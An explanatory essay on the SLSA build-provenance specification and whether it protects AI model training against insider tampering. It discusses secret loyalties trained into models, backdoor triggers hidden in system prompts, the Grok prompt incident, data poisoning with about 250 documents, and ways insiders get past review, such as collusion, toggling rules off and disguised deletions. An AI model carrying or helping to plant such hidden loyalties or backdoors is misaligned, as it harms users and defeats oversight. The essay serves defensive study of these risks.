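# What the SLSA build-provenance threat model assumes about privileged insiders

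## How SLSA records where software came from

Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA) is an industry specification for proving that a released piece of software came from known source code through a known process. It belongs to the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body that works on the security of freely shared code. Software makers follow its rules when they build and release programs, and the people who install those programs can use the resulting records to decide what to accept. SLSA was designed for ordinary programs, but it defines an artifact, the thing whose origin a record describes, as any fixed blob of data. An AI model fits that definition because it is a very large file of numbers that a company produces by running code over data. This raises the question of how much of SLSA would carry over to training and releasing a model, and the harder question of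 how much protection remains when the person tampering works for the company.

### The gap between source code and the shipped file

Programmers write human-readable source code, but customers install a file built from it. The build process translates the source into machine instructions, adds components that other people wrote (its dependencies), and packages the result. Colleagues review the source and scanners search it for flaws, but customers can rely on those checks only if the installed file came from the reviewed source. In the SolarWinds attack, intruders broke into the build platform of SolarWinds, which makes network-management software, and installed an implant that added malicious behaviour during each build.

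SLSA distinguishes source integrity from build integrity. Source integrity means that the source code represents what its producer (the organisation that owns and releases the software) intended, and that nobody altered it after the producer accepted it. Build integrity means that the released file was built from the correct, unmodified inputs using the producer's build instructions, and that nobody altered it between stages. Neither covers quality, so a program with a perfect record of its origin may still be full of bugs.

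SLSA keeps access control and adds evidence that accompanies each file, so that someone with a stray permission cannot substitute their own file undetected. A company could instead rely on access control alone, configuring its systems so that software can go from source to release only through official channels. According to the specification, such configurations are very hard to get right and harder to keep right, and people eventually end up with permissions they should not have.

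### Hashes, signatures and attestations

The evidence depends on cryptographic hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short string that a standard formula derives from a file's contents, and nobody can feasibly find a different file with the same hash. A digital signature is a string that only the holder of a private key can compute for a given message, and that anyone with the matching public key can check.

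An attestation combines them in a signed, machine-readable statement about a file, which it identifies by its hash. Attestations can cover many subjects, such as the outcome of a code review or the results of a test run. SLSA centres on provenance, an attestation that records which platform produced a file, by what process and from which inputs. The hash ties the record to one exact file and the signature ties it to one key, but whoever controls the key can still sign a false statement. Much of SLSA therefore concerns who can access the key and who can influence what is signed with it.

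### One build from start to finish

Suppose a small firm is about to release a new version of a backup program. It uses a build platform, SLSA's term for all the hardware, software, people and organisations that one must trust to run a build faithfully. GitHub Actions, a commercial service that runs builds for its customers, is a typical example. The firm's developer is a tenant of the platform, meaning an untrusted user who defines a build.

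The developer starts the build by submitting external parameters, the inputs that a tenant controls and someone must later check. The main one here is a reference to a revision in the firm's source repository. Others might specify an operating system or set an option. Often, a new revision triggers the build automatically.

The control plane, which is the part of the platform that starts each build and signs its provenance, then reads the parameters and fetches the source and any other initial inputs. It also sets up a build environment, typically a virtual machine or a container (a sealed-off compartment on a shared computer). On the strictest platforms, each build gets a new environment that no other build can access. The SLSA build model has no separate category for source code. It treats the reference to the repository as an external parameter and the fetched code as a dependency, along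 with compilers and libraries. This is convenient for AI because training data and earlier versions of a model can also be recorded as dependencies.

The tenant's own steps run inside the environment. They can do almost anything, including downloading more components, and they finish by producing one or more output files. Because the tenant fully controls the environment, a strict platform keeps the signing key out of it. A malicious step with access to the key could sign a false account of the build.

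When the build steps end, the control plane writes and signs the provenance. It contains the hash of the output, the identity of the platform, the type of build and the external parameters. It may also list the dependencies that the build fetched, but the specification requires only best effort for that list, even at its highest build level. Readers can therefore rely on the parameters far more than on the dependency list.

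The last part, verification, happens elsewhere and perhaps much later. A verifier is the person or system that checks provenance before accepting a file. It may be the firm's own deployment system, a public package registry, or a customer. Every verifier needs roots of trust, a list of the platforms and signing keys it accepts and the level up to which it trusts each one. It checks the signature against that list and confirms that the hash in the provenance matches the file. Then it compares the rest of the provenance with its expectations, which are the values it requires, such as the right repository, platform and parameters. It should reject a file whose provenance contains a parameter it does not recognise.

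The two halves of the check catch different attacks. If someone replaces the backup program on the download server, the hash no longer matches and the file fails the check. If an attacker instead copies the firm's source code, adds a few lines, and builds the copy on the same platform, the signature is genuine and the hash is correct. Only the repository name is wrong, so a verifier that checks only the signature would accept the file. According to the specification, "provenance doesn't do anything unless somebody inspects it", so a verifier that skips the check entirely gets no protection.

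### The levels

SLSA grades the strength of all this in two tracks, one for builds and one for source code. In the table, a protected branch is a line of development on which the organisation enforces its rules, usually the one that releases come from.

| Level | What it adds | What that is good for |
|---|---|---|
| Build L1 | Provenance exists and identifies the file by its hash, though possibly without a signature | Catching mistakes; forgery is trivial |
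| Build L2 | A hosted platform runs the build, instead of somebody's workstation, and its control plane generates and signs the provenance | Detecting tampering after the build |
| Build L3 | The platform isolates every build from every other and keeps the signing key away from the tenant's steps | Preventing tampering during the build |
| Source L1 | A version control system stores the code and gives each revision a fixed identity | Knowing exactly which code one is talking about |
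| Source L2 | Nobody can rewrite the history, and the system issues an attestation for each new revision with its time and author | Tracing each change to a person |
| Source L3 | The system continuously enforces the organisation's own technical rules on protected branches, for example that every change passes the tests | Evidence that the rules were in force |
| Source L4 | Two trusted people must agree to every change to a protected branch | Stopping one person from changing the code alone |

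The tracks are independent, which is easy to miss when a supplier advertises a single number. A file at Build L3 may come from source code that meets no SLSA level. Its provenance gives strong assurance that the platform built it from a particular revision, but none about how that revision was produced. Conversely, two people may carefully review every line of source code before a colleague builds the release on a laptop.

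A level also covers only the file's own build, not its dependencies. The reason is again practical. If Build L3 required every dependency to be at Build L3, each project would have to wait for the whole chain behind it, back to the compiler that compiled the compiler. A verifier who cares about the dependencies has to fetch the provenance of each one and repeat the check. This limit is sensible for a backup program. But a model passes through a long series of builds, each starting from the output of the last, so checking only the final build could leave most of the chain unexamined.

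SLSA's level numbers have changed meaning, and the old ones still appear in documents and tool names. Version 0.1, which the SLSA blog dates to June 2021, had a single scale from SLSA 1 to SLSA 4, and each level combined source, build and provenance requirements. Under SLSA's *Requirements* for that version, the top level included two-person review of every change and a hermetic build, meaning a build with no network access and with all its inputs declared and fixed in advance. It also included rules on platform administrators, which later versions dropped. OpenSSF's *Draft Version 1.0 of SLSA Open for Comments* (2023) explained the move from a single scale to tracks as a way to make adoption easier. The finished version 1.0, which SLSA (2023) announced on 19 April, had only the Build track, with three levels. Version 1.1, which SLSA (2025) published in April, mostly clarified the text. Version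 1.2, which SLSA (2025) released on 24 November, brought back the rules on source code in a much fuller form.

Version 1.2 was still current in late November 2026. The SLSA community was still drafting two more tracks, a Build Environment track for detecting tampering with build machines and a Dependency track for recording how outside components enter a project. The specification no longer requires hermetic builds and mentions them only as a possible part of a future Build L4, so "SLSA 4" in an older document doesn't match any current level.

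### How a company makes and releases a model

Making a large language model begins with data. The developer gathers text, computer code and often images from the web, licensed collections and the output of other models. Programs then filter the material, remove duplicates, set the proportion of each kind, and split everything into tokens, the short fragments of text that a model takes in. The result is an enormous set of files that no one has read in full.

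Pre-training turns that data into a model. The model starts as random numbers called weights, billions of them or more. The training program gives it a stretch of text, has it predict the next token, and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. It repeats this across thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Hardware fails often at that scale, so the program regularly saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint, and resumes from the latest one after a crash. A single run produces many checkpoints, any of which could become the starting point for further work.

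A model that has only been pre-trained can reliably do little besides continue text. Post-training produces the behaviour that users see. The developer trains the model on example conversations, then uses reinforcement learning, in which a person, a program or another model scores its answers and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Post-training uses far less data than pre-training but has a disproportionate effect on what the model refuses, whose instructions it follows and what goals it seems to have. Several teams carry it out over many rounds, passing checkpoints between them.

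The developer next tests what a candidate checkpoint can do and whether it behaves safely, and somebody uses the results to decide whether to release it. In the conversion stage, engineers usually rewrite the weights at lower numerical precision, so that the model runs faster and more cheaply, and split them into pieces that fit on the machines that will run it. In the last stage, serving, those machines load the weights and answer users' requests. The company adds other software around the model: a system prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first word), filters on inputs and outputs, and a router that chooses which of several models will answer. Some developers also publish the weights, and anyone who downloads them is then in the position of a verifier.

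Somebody with the right access could change a file at every one of these stages.

| Stage | What a tamperer could change |
|---|---|
| Data | Documents in the collection; the filtering code; the proportions of the mixture |
| Pre-training | The training code and its settings; a saved checkpoint, before the run resumes from it |
| Post-training | The example conversations; the scoring model or its instructions; the checkpoint that a round starts from |
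| Evaluation | The tests or the recorded results; the checkpoint itself, once the tests are over |
| Conversion | The conversion program; the converted weights |
| Serving | The weights on the machines; the system prompt; the router's settings |

In SLSA's terms, each training run is a build. The training code, the data and the starting checkpoint are its dependencies, the settings are external parameters, and the new checkpoint is the output. Only some of the changes in the table are easy to detect. Swapping a finished checkpoint changes the hash, so anyone who kept the hash of the approved file can detect the swap in seconds. But if someone slips a few thousand documents into the training data before the run begins, the provenance could correctly record the altered data set's hash and show no sign that anything was wrong.

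Converting a checkpoint changes its hash, even when the conversion is honest, so a test result that refers to the hash of the checkpoint the evaluators tested does not by itself apply to the served file. Someone also has to supply provenance for the conversion, with the tested checkpoint as its input and the served file as its output. Without that provenance, users have to take the company's word that they are talking to the model that was tested.

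### Secret loyalties

The most serious kind of tampering would target what the model tries to do. A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group that has been trained into a model. Such a model could behave flawlessly for almost everyone. It might write sound code for thousands of customers but give one ministry code with a subtle flaw that only the loyalty's beneficiary knows how to use. It might also slant its advice whenever a question affects the beneficiary's business or political fortunes. The loyalty becomes more useful to whoever put it there as people hand over more work to the model.

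Computer security usually separates confidentiality, which covers theft and leaks, from integrity, which the SLSA specification defines as protection against tampering or unauthorised modification at any stage of the software's life. Copying a model's weights breaches confidentiality, while retraining them to favour oneself breaches integrity. The victims of the retraining are in much the same position as SolarWinds' customers, because they receive something other than what the producer's declared process should have made.

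They are also less likely to find out by examining the product. A reviewer can read suspect source code and compare two revisions line by line, but two model checkpoints differ in billions of numbers, and no current method can reliably determine a model's loyalties from its weights. Tests help, but they cover only a tiny share of the situations a model will meet, and a model with a loyalty that appears only under rare conditions could pass all of them. A trustworthy record of how the model was made therefore matters more than it does for a backup program.

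Such a record can be complete and correct even when the model has bad goals, and cryptography cannot change that. The model may have picked up those goals by accident, for instance from careless scoring in post-training, or an insider may have placed the loyalty in an approved data set without the reviewers noticing. It is also unclear what counts as "unauthorised" when the tamperer is senior enough to authorise the change. SLSA defines source integrity by the intent of the producer, which is an organisation. A draft of version 1.0 acknowledged that SLSA had no easy way to define an organisation's intent, and used the approval of two authorised representatives as an approximation.

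## Which attackers SLSA defends against and whom it trusts

### What the attacker wants

The Build track assumes an attacker who wants to secretly add unofficial behaviour to a package, SLSA's word for a file that a producer distributes. Building a malicious file is easy, because almost anyone can open an account on a build platform, but the attacker must also get past a verifier that compares the file's provenance with its expectations. SLSA's *Verifying build platforms* therefore defines the attacker's goal in terms of provenance. If a build with external parameters P would produce file X, and a build with different parameters P′ would produce file Y, the attacker wants provenance stating that a build with parameters P produced Y.

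In the backup program example, P is the firm's own repository and release revision, and X is the program the firm means to ship. P′ is the attacker's copy of the repository, with a few added lines that send every backup to a stranger, and Y is the resulting program. An honest platform that builds the copy will sign provenance linking P′ to Y, and customers who check the repository name will reject the file. But if the attacker can get provenance linking P to Y, the file will pass the signature, hash and repository name checks.

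An attacker can get misleading provenance that links output Y to build parameters P in two ways. The first is to interfere with a legitimate build that uses P so that it produces Y, for example by swapping a source file on the build machine after the platform has fetched the right one. The second is to run the build with different parameters, P′, and falsify its provenance. Build L3 counters the first attack by isolating builds from one another, and the second by keeping the signing key and nearly every field of the provenance out of the tenant's reach.

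Even at Build L3, the tenant's own build steps may report the hash of the output, and the control plane need not check it. Someone could build from a malicious repository and report the hash of the honest program instead. SLSA regards this as harmless because a verifier will reject the provenance for naming the wrong repository. The attacker would benefit only from provenance that links good build parameters to a bad file.

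The definition also assumes that P can be trusted. If someone has put the malicious lines in the firm's own repository, a faithful build with P produces a malicious program and the attacker needs no false provenance. The Source track covers that case separately, where the attacker's goal is to get unofficial behaviour into protected source code by bypassing the organisation's process for approving changes. The same division applies to a model. If P names the training code and the approved data set, an attacker needs false provenance to train on other data, but not to train on documents they have got into the approved set.

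### Three attackers for builds and three for source

For assessments of build platforms, SLSA defines three kinds of attacker, each with all the powers of the one before. It defines a parallel set for source control systems, which host repositories and enforce the rules on who may change them.

| Attacker | Powers over builds | Powers over source |
|---|---|---|
| Project contributor | Start builds of their own, set the parameters and run any code inside them; read and copy the target's source | Upload new content; propose changes to protected branches |
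| Project maintainer | Change the target's source and build from it; change its build configuration; start new builds under its identity | Define the repository's purpose; add or remove contributors and permissions; change the security controls and the rules for approving changes |
| Administrator of the platform or source control system | Run any code on the platform; read and alter network traffic; use the control plane's secret keys; log in to build environments remotely | Change the source in spite of the maintainers' rules; change how the system itself behaves; use its secret keys |

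The contributor has the fewest powers, but anyone could be a contributor to an open-source project. On 11 May 2026, attackers who started as contributors reached the formal goal. According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), they published 84 malicious files across 42 packages from the open-source web development libraries TanStack on npm, the main registry for JavaScript code. They first proposed a change from their own copy of a TanStack repository. A misconfigured workflow ran the proposed code with the real repository's privileges, and that code planted altered components in a cache that the release build later used. During the release, the planted code took an identity token from the build machine's memory and used it to publish the packages.

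The provenance on those packages named the expected platform, repository and workflow, so a verifier checking those fields would have accepted every file. npm's built-in provenance reaches only Build L2, although several reports described the packages as carrying valid Build L3 attestations. According to SLSA, a platform meeting L3 would have blocked the poisoned cache. L3 would not have fixed the workflow that let the attackers in, because SLSA doesn't cover whether a project has configured its workflows safely.

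A maintainer can change the real source and build from it, and the provenance will correctly name the real repository. The Build track helps only afterwards, by recording where the code came from. In one of SLSA's examples, a contractor with access to the repository of SushiSwap, a cryptocurrency exchange, pushed a change that redirected funds to themself. A second person reviewing the change could have caught it, which is why SLSA needs a Source track as well as a Build track.

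An administrator of the build platform can reach the formal goal most directly, by using the platform's own key to sign a statement that P produced Y. The signature would be genuine, so a verifier with only the file and its provenance could not tell that the statement was false. SLSA tells consumers to evaluate how well a platform would resist such an administrator, but its levels do not measure this. Build L3 requires provenance to be "strongly resistant to forgery by tenants", while for administrators the specification lists questions to ask, such as roughly how many employees have privileged access.

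The recommended checks on provenance assume an even weaker attacker, roughly a contributor with upload rights. This attacker can start a build and publish to the package registry, but cannot write to the source repository and has no insider access to any trusted system. The checks on source code assume someone who can create revisions and get users to fetch them, but cannot subvert the producer's controls. A company worried about its own staff could therefore carry out every recommended check and still be exposed to them.

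### Threats A to I

SLSA version 1.2 sorts attacks by where they happen, from the producer (A) to the user (I), and marks what SLSA does about each one. Some entries are labeled with a level. Others are labeled "expectations", which means that the verifier has to compare the provenance with known values. The table counts these as prevented because a program can make the comparison once the level has supplied the provenance. The label "verification" means that someone has to judge whether a platform keeps its own administrators under control, which a program cannot do.

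| Threat | Prevented by a level | Left to the verifier's judgement | Not addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Producer | — | — | A producer that intends harm |
| B. Modifying the source | Rewritten history and forged authorship (Source L2); skipped checks (Source L3); unreviewed changes (Source L4) | A repository administrator who switches off the rules | Collusion; deceived or careless reviewers |
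| C. Source code management | — | An administrator of the hosting service who abuses their access | Flaws in the hosting software |
| D. External build parameters | Wrong repository, branch, build steps or options (Build L1 and expectations) | — | — |
| E. Build process | False provenance (Build L2); interference between builds, stolen keys and poisoned caches (Build L3) | An attacker with a platform administrator's access | — |
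| F. Artifact publication | Missing provenance or an altered file (Build L1); altered provenance (Build L2); the wrong platform (expectations) | — | — |
| G. Distribution channel | As for F, if the user checks the file after receiving it | — | — |
| H. Package selection | A public package that takes the name of an internal one (Build L2 and expectations) | — | A package whose name merely resembles the intended one |
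| I. Usage | — | — | Unsafe use of a sound package |

All three entries in the middle column concern administrators, and SLSA handles them in essentially the same way. The system must have controls to prevent and detect abuse, such as two-person approvals and audit logs, and consumers should not accept its claims unless they trust those controls. But a file's provenance doesn't show whether the controls are adequate, so a verifier has to assess them separately before putting the platform on its list.

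An early draft, SLSA's *Threats and mitigations*, instead assigned abuse by source platform administrators to the old top level, SLSA 4, with the remedy still "TBD". For build platforms, it had only a note to write something similar. By version 1.0, SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* left the threat of a compromised build administrator to the verifier, much as the current text does. That version also listed source threats but did not address them, which SLSA later did with the Source track. The letters labeling the threats also changed between versions, so a letter in an older document may refer to a different threat. Even within version 1.2, the verification chapter lists tampering in transit under I, while the threat list puts it under G.

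Two further weaknesses are not in the lettered list. Every dependency, including each earlier checkpoint of a model, has its own threats A to I, which SLSA does not yet address explicitly. The verifier's record of expectations is also a weakness, because someone who can edit it can add the attacker's repository to the approved ones. Under SLSA, such edits should need authorisation, for example from a second person. This matters most inside a single company, where the people who build the file and the people who check it may have the same manager.

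### Two meanings of "insider"

The specification uses "insider" for people in two different positions, which can make its statements about Build L3 seem contradictory. Its description of the level lists "insider threats" among the causes of tampering that the level prevents. Here the insider is a tenant of the build platform, typically an employee of the producer who is entitled to start builds. The chapter on verification warns that the level gives no protection when "a malicious insider", in this case an administrator of the platform, compromises the platform itself.

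Two of SLSA's examples, about an imaginary service called Awesome Builder, illustrate the difference. In one, the owner of a software project uses a debugging feature to log in to the build machine and alter a build in progress. At Build L3 the provenance must list every external parameter, and the owner's remote session counts as one. The session therefore appears in the provenance, and the verifier rejects the file because the session does not match the expectations. In the other example, the platform lets its on-call engineers log in to build machines to fix faults, and an attacker uses that access to alter a build. No SLSA level covers this attack. The only advice is for consumers to refuse the platform's provenance unless they trust its controls on such access.

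The two intruders might type the same commands, but a tenant is limited by the control plane, which administrators control.

Build L2 already offers some protection against the first kind of insider, mainly by deterring people with something to lose, such as employees who could be fired. It therefore requires some control against tampering with provenance but sets no minimum strength for it. At Build L3, a tenant would have to exploit a vulnerability that SLSA considers beyond most adversaries. The SolarWinds intruders came from outside, but once they had taken over the build platform they could do what a malicious administrator could, and a signature from that platform would have offered little assurance.

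Whether an employee is a tenant or an administrator depends on who runs the platform. A small firm that uses GitHub Actions has only tenants on its staff. The administrators work for GitHub, which has little reason to care about the firm's backup program. A company that runs its own platform employs both tenants and administrators, and SLSA allows one person to fill several roles. An AI developer that operates its own training cluster is in this position. If the cluster met Build L3, the developer could fairly claim protection against a researcher who submits training runs, but not against the engineers who maintain the cluster.

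### A producer that intends harm

Threat A covers a producer that deliberately makes software to harm its users, or that otherwise does not deserve their trust. SLSA's example is SpySheriff, a malicious program sold as anti-spyware. Such a producer could meet every requirement in both tracks. Two employees would review the malicious code, an isolated platform would build it, and the provenance would be accurate in every field. SLSA therefore states that its controls cannot directly mitigate this kind of attack.

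The specification gives consumers other reasons to trust a producer. One is that the code is open source and has many active users, who may notice something bad during review or soon afterwards. Provenance helps a little here, since it forces malicious behaviour into source code that the public can read. SLSA has no solution to a malicious producer of closed source software. The other reason is that the law, or the organisation's reputation, gives it enough incentive to behave. The specification calls the decision to trust a producer "a judgement call with no straightforward answer".

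These grounds can also disappear without any change in the provenance. The early draft describes the author of a popular browser extension who sells the rights to a new owner, who then makes the extension secretly mine bitcoin on users' computers. The repository and build platform could stay the same, so automated verification would not flag the change. Users who trusted the extension because of its author's reputation would be relying on someone who no longer controlled it.

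The grounds for trust are weaker for AI models. Publishing a model's weights is not equivalent to publishing source code, because outsiders cannot determine the model's loyalties by reading its weights. The developer would also have to publish the training code and data, and somebody would have to examine them. Legal and reputational incentives depend on a fair chance of getting caught, which is lower when a secret loyalty is visible only to its beneficiary.

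Whether an attack falls under A or B depends on what the organisation intended. The SushiSwap contractor's change falls under B because SushiSwap did not want it, but the same change would fall under A if the whole organisation had been in on the theft. The early draft used approval by two people as a proxy for intent, so it had to leave collusion between two people out of scope. The proxy also leaves it unclear whether an executive who orders a harmful change is attacking the producer or acting on its behalf.

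### Why SLSA trusts platforms

Two of the rules in SLSA's *Guiding principles* account for most of these choices. The first is "trust platforms, verify artifacts". A security engineer studies a build platform once, in detail, and decides the highest SLSA level at which to trust its signing key. After that, software can check each new file automatically. The manual work therefore grows with the number of platforms, of which there may be a handful, rather than the number of files, of which there may be thousands. For the same reason, SLSA recommends that teams within an organisation share one well-protected platform instead of each running its own.

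The second rule is "trust code, not individuals". Without provenance, anyone with permission to upload to a package registry can replace a program, so users depend on all those people to be honest and keep their passwords safe. SLSA is meant to let users trace each file back to source code instead, because code stays fixed and people can analyse it, while individuals make mistakes, lose their credentials and sometimes act maliciously. If the system works, a trusted individual cannot tamper with the code between its acceptance into the repository and its arrival on a user's machine.

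This second argument only partly holds for a model. People can analyse the training code, but not the whole data set or the finished weights. Tracing a model back to its inputs therefore still leaves reviewers to check the data, which is harder to review than SLSA assumes.

Neither rule removes the need to trust people, since trusting a platform means trusting its administrators. The principles describe a trusted computing base, the set of components whose failure would defeat the whole scheme, as unavoidable. A user who doubts the build platform could check it with a second system, but that system would also need checking, as would the compiler, the operating system and the hardware underneath, so at some point the user has to accept something without further proof.

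A designer can choose where that point lies. SLSA's account of the TanStack attack explains that users at Build L2 trust each individual developer, because a developer who can influence the pipeline can compromise the build. At Build L3 they trust the platform instead. GitHub's current route to L3 requires developers to use a shared build workflow instead of writing their own, so users must trust whoever controls that workflow. As SLSA puts it, "the trust root moves rather than disappears". The draft Build Environment track would have platforms run on computers that can measure their own state in hardware, which adds the hardware's maker to the trusted base.

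This is a good trade for open source software, where users trust a few companies with professional security teams instead of thousands of strangers. It is less clearly good against privileged insiders, because an administrator of a shared platform can tamper with everything built on it.

SLSA recognises one way to avoid depending on a single platform, which it calls verified reproducible builds. Two or more independent platforms build the same source and compare the results, so if a dishonest administrator tampered with the build on one of them, its output wouldn't match. Rebuilders that run the same pipeline software aren't independent enough, because one flaw in it could compromise them all. If the source is closed, its owner must either show it to outside rebuilders, which SLSA considers unacceptable in many cases, or set up several independent rebuilders in-house, which is likely to be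 prohibitively expensive.

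## Two-party review of code, settings and training data

SLSA's main defence against an insider who tampers with the source is two-party review, the Source L4 rule that two trusted people must agree to every change to a protected branch. According to SLSA's account of a working session on the draft Source track, the rule was controversial within the community, which had put it off for lack of agreement. Large companies tend to adopt it early, but a project with one maintainer has no second person to approve changes. The drafters brought it back because they considered it the strongest control against many kinds of source tampering, and made it the top level so that small projects could still reach the lower three.

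### What Source L4 requires

The *Source* chapter of SLSA 1.2 defines a trusted person as a human whom the organisation has authorised to propose and approve changes. A change written by a trusted person, such as an employee, needs approval from one other trusted person, while a change from anyone else, such as an outside volunteer, needs approval from two.

The approval must cover the final version of the change. Otherwise an attacker could show a colleague something harmless, wait for the approval, and add bad code before merging. *SLSA dip*, BoostSecurity Labs' analysis of attacks on GitHub repositories, describes a less obvious variant. The attacker approves a colleague's honest change, then uses their own write access to add bad code to it, so the existing approval is the attacker's own. GitHub has a setting against the first attack that discards old approvals when new code arrives,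 and one against the second that requires a fresh approval for the most recent addition.

An approval also applies to only one context, typically one repository and one branch. Without this rule, an attacker could copy a repository, get a friend to approve a change in the copy, and present the change to the original project as already reviewed. At an AI developer, the rule would matter mostly inside the company. Researchers run many small experiments, and a reviewer may reasonably approve an odd reward setting for a trial that nobody will release. If the setting later moves to the main training run, somebody has to review it again.

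SLSA also requires the source control system to show reviewers the differences between the old and new versions of plain text files. For other files, SLSA only recommends showing something a person can understand, such as a rendered image. It gives the example of a picture file containing a malicious message, a change that a reviewer cannot judge from the altered bytes alone.

An attacker can also hide malicious code in a pair of revisions, one that adds the code and one that removes it. The reviewer sees no net change, but the bad revision becomes part of the branch's history. The attacker could then start a training run from that revision, because a verifier may accept any revision reachable from the protected branch. SLSA's remedy is to put every revision through the full process or to merge the whole series as a single revision.

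The remaining rule is an exception that lets an organisation permanently allow a "trusted robot" to merge changes that two people have not reviewed. SLSA's examples are programs that move code between repositories and Dependabot, a GitHub tool that updates a project's dependencies. A robot qualifies only if nobody can unilaterally influence its identity or its code. The threat list in the same version is stricter. It calls for two reviewers even when a robot wrote the change, and advises producers to remove exceptions altogether. In one example, a company exempts documentation from review, identifying it by the .md file extension, and an attacker submits a malicious program called help.md.

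An AI developer could make a worse version of this mistake. The document that describes how a model should behave is prose and may well be stored in an .md file, so exempting documentation from review could also exempt one of the most influential inputs to post-training.

### Switching a rule off and on again

A repository administrator could get around all of these rules by turning off the review requirement, pushing a change, and turning the requirement back on, leaving the settings as they were before. Source L3 addresses this by requiring control continuity. For each rule an organisation claims to enforce, the source control system tracks the revision at which enforcement began. If anyone adds a revision while the rule is off, continuity is lost and has to start again from a later revision. The system must also write its provenance at the time of each change, which makes the record harder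 to alter afterwards.

Suppose revisions 1 to 100 of some training code all went through review. An administrator switches off the review rule, adds revision 101 without review, and switches the rule back on. A colleague then adds revision 102 with the usual review. Under SLSA, the claim of continuous review now starts at revision 102 instead of revision 1. Revision 102 still contains the unreviewed lines from 101, but the claim is correct because it does not cover revisions before its starting point.

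A verifier therefore needs to know when continuity began as well as which level a revision has. The short summary issued for each revision need not include the start date, since SLSA lists the length of continuity only as a possible future addition. The full source provenance should reveal the gap to a verifier who checks it. A developer that adopts Source L4 today also promises nothing about the training code it wrote earlier, even if every future model will run on that code.

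SLSA allows companies to remove material from the history under a documented process when they have to delete it for legal or privacy reasons. The specification recommends that each deletion require an administrator and at least one other trusted person, and that the company log it. It requires neither, and the logs may stay private, so a deletion may leave no public trace. Such deletions are presumably rare in a code repository but could be routine in a collection of training data, where people may ask a company to erase their personal details. After a model had trained on planted documents, an insider could remove them and disguise the removal as one of these deletions.

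### Collusion, deception and careless approval

SLSA does not currently address collusion between two trusted people, malicious code that looks benign to the reviewer, or approval without reading.

SLSA suggests that a producer could counter collusion by requiring more reviewers or more senior ones, with diminishing returns. How much this helps depends on who picks the reviewers. Suppose, for illustration, that a repository has 50 possible reviewers, each with an independent 2% chance of being willing to help an attacker or too careless to notice the attack. If the system assigns one reviewer at random, the attack succeeds 2% of the time. If the attacker chooses the reviewer and knows their colleagues well, the attack succeeds whenever at least one of the 50 is suitable, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Requiring two reviewers of the attacker's choice reduces this only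 to about 26%. Random assignment would help far more, though a random colleague may understand the code less well and so be easier to fool. SLSA doesn't require random assignment. Assuming independence is also optimistic, since a reviewer who reports to the author may find it hard to refuse.

BoostSecurity Labs describes how an attacker could exploit careless approval, by picking a reviewer known for approving quickly or sending the change when reviewers are tired. The company sees no good solution beyond auditing past reviews and reminding the fastest approvers to be more careful. Keeping changes small also helps, because people skim a change with thousands of lines. Automated scanners can catch some deceptive code, but a competent attacker would run the same scanners first.

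A deceptive author has many ways to hide deliberate flaws in training code. For example, a flaw that makes a data filter skip one group of websites could pass for an ordinary mistake. The run would not crash, and the resulting model might score just as well on every test.

SLSA recommends that reviews cover at least the security-relevant properties of the code, partly to avoid arguments about variable names. But in training code it is hard to tell which properties are relevant to security. For example, changing the proportions of two data sources seems to be about performance, but it could also double the model's exposure to planted documents.

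### What a reviewer can read

How well Source L4 would carry over to a model depends on whether a second person can understand the input in question.

| Input | Can a second person review it? | What could still get past them |
|---|---|---|
| Training code | Yes, line by line | A deliberate flaw that resembles a mistake |
| Configuration | Yes, and it is usually short | A setting whose effect appears only after training |
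| Reward definitions | Yes, if they are code or written instructions; hardly, if the scorer is itself a trained model | A criterion that favours somebody in rare cases |
| Behaviour specification | Yes | Vague wording that leaves room for a hidden preference |
| System prompt | Yes | An innocent-looking phrase that activates a backdoor |
| Web data | Only a tiny sample | A few hundred planted documents |
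| Human ratings | Each rating, but not the reason for it | Biased ratings that resemble honest disagreement |
| Model-generated data | Yes, but reading may reveal nothing | Traits of the model that generated it |

Code, configuration, written reward definitions, specifications and prompts are close enough to ordinary source code that the rules could apply almost unchanged. Reviewers would need to think about effects as well as wording. For example, an instruction telling a scoring model to prefer answers that cite "established industry sources" would favour a businessman who owns most of those sources, even though it sounds like a rule about quality.

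System prompts deserve the same protection as code, though it is easy to let staff change them at any time. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report on tampering with AI models, points out that a malicious system prompt could contain the trigger for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular input. A reviewer who didn't know the trigger would see only a slightly odd phrase.

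### The Grok system prompt

In May 2025, someone circumvented xAI's existing code review process for prompts to change how its chatbot Grok responded, according to the company. On 14 May, Grok began answering unrelated posts on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. TechCrunch reported one such reply to a question about a baseball player's salary. In a statement on X the next day, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of Grok's reply bot at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time. The change violated company policy, xAI said, and directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

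The company did not name the person or explain how they had done it. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, to add checks so that employees could not change the prompt without review, and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers 24 hours a day. In February, users had already found an instruction in Grok's prompt to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said then that an employee had added it without asking anyone for confirmation.

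Two-party review suits this kind of change well because the prompt was text, and a second person would probably have questioned the new instruction at once. But requiring review in a repository protects users only if the live service accepts prompts from nowhere else. If an employee can edit the prompt directly on the serving machines, the model may receive a prompt that nobody else reviewed, even if every change in the repository was reviewed. Publishing the prompts on GitHub has the same weakness, since outsiders cannot check that the published text is the text in use.

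xAI also found out quickly because the result was so conspicuous. A prompt that slanted Grok's advice to one government department would not have filled X with screenshots.

### Training data that nobody can read in full

There is too much pre-training data for ordinary review. Banerjee and Aarne consider a hypothetical model with 5 trillion parameters that trains on 100 trillion tokens. Someone who read 300 tokens a minute, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would get through 36 million tokens a year and need about 2.8 million years to read all the data once.

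A few hundred documents can be enough to plant a simple backdoor in a language model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) trained models from scratch at four sizes between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, giving larger models proportionately more text, up to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared. A hundred documents did not work reliably, but 250 were enough at every size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest model, those 250 documents made up less than 0.0002% of the training data.

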